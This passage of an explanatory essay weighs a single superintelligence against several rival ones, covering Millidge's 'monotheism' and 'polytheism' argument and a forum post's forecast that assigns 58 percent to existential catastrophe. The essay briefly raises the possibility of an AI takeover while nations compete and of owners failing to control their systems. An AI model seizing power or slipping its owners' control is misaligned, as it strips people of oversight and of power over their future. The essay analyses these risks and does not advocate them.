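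But the five governments might not be independent, because a rivalry that leads one to suspend elections could lead the others to do so too. Superintelligence could also make any tyranny harder to overthrow, since a ruler with loyal machines would no longer need loyal soldiers. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. A singleton's nationality therefore doesn't guarantee how it will govern, and one that states form by treaty may need separate branches that can check one another.

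Millidge's main argument for several AIs is that people could learn from mistakes. He calls a world with one superintelligence "monotheism" and a world with several "polytheism", terms that also appear in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025. Under monotheism, the first superintelligence has to have the right aims, because nobody will get a second try. He doubts that people would succeed. He thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to make GPT-4 safe without seeing it or its predecessors, whereas a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked fairly well. States with separate superintelligences could likewise watch one another's experiments and copy what worked.

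Another disadvantage of competition, he writes, is that it can gradually change what the competitors value. An AI that spends some of its resources on helping people will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth. The same could happen to states. If two states start equal, and one grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 9 percent because it spends more on its citizens' welfare, the first will be about two and a half times as large after a century. The more generous state would then have to cut that spending or accept a weaker position. A singleton would not face this pressure, but nothing would force it to be generous either.

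A balance at least keeps the choice open, since several states can agree to form a singleton later, while people who regret forming one may be unable to break it up. But waiting helps only if the states use the time well, because if the yearly risk stays constant, each year adds to the chance that they will never get to choose.

### One author's forecast

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post on an online forum, estimates about a 17 percent chance of a unipolar outcome, in which one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. It gives about a 25 percent chance to a multipolar outcome, in which no nation gains such an advantage this century, and the remaining 58 percent to existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or loses its power.

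The figures come from two judgements about what the leading AI project will attempt and how the attempt will end.

| Outcome attempted | Chance of the attempt | Chance that it avoids catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The author thinks a bid for dominance is more likely than an attempt at a shared outcome, but much more likely to end in catastrophe, because it would involve secrecy, neglect of safety and more opportunities for misuse. One commenter thought the post assumed, without argument, that AI would give some nation a widely recognised decisive advantage before AI became a danger to everyone. The author denied claiming this and said the most likely outcome was an AI takeover while the nations were still competing. Another commenter pointed out that a global nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.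 The author agreed and revised the post, which now says that civilisation would probably recover and face the same choice again.

The numbers are one person's guesses, and the ranking changes easily. If a bid for dominance had an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, the unipolar outcome would rise to 33 percent and overtake the multipolar one. The multipolar outcome's 25 percent also includes much more than a lasting balance between rivals. In two of the post's four multipolar stories, the nuclear states end up running a single superintelligence project together, which could be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. In another, the winner gives up its advantage and shares its power with all of humanity. Only the remaining story begins with a standoff between comparable powers, and it ends in a treaty that superintelligences enforce.

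The forecast also leaves open whether owners can control their systems. If careful owners can, much of the 58 percent disappears. If no attempt of either kind ended in catastrophe, the forecast's figures would give a two in three chance of a unipolar world and a one in three chance of a multipolar one. Better control would make both outcomes safer, but it would also remove much of the obstacle to a singleton in this forecast, which is that most attempts to create one fail disastrously.
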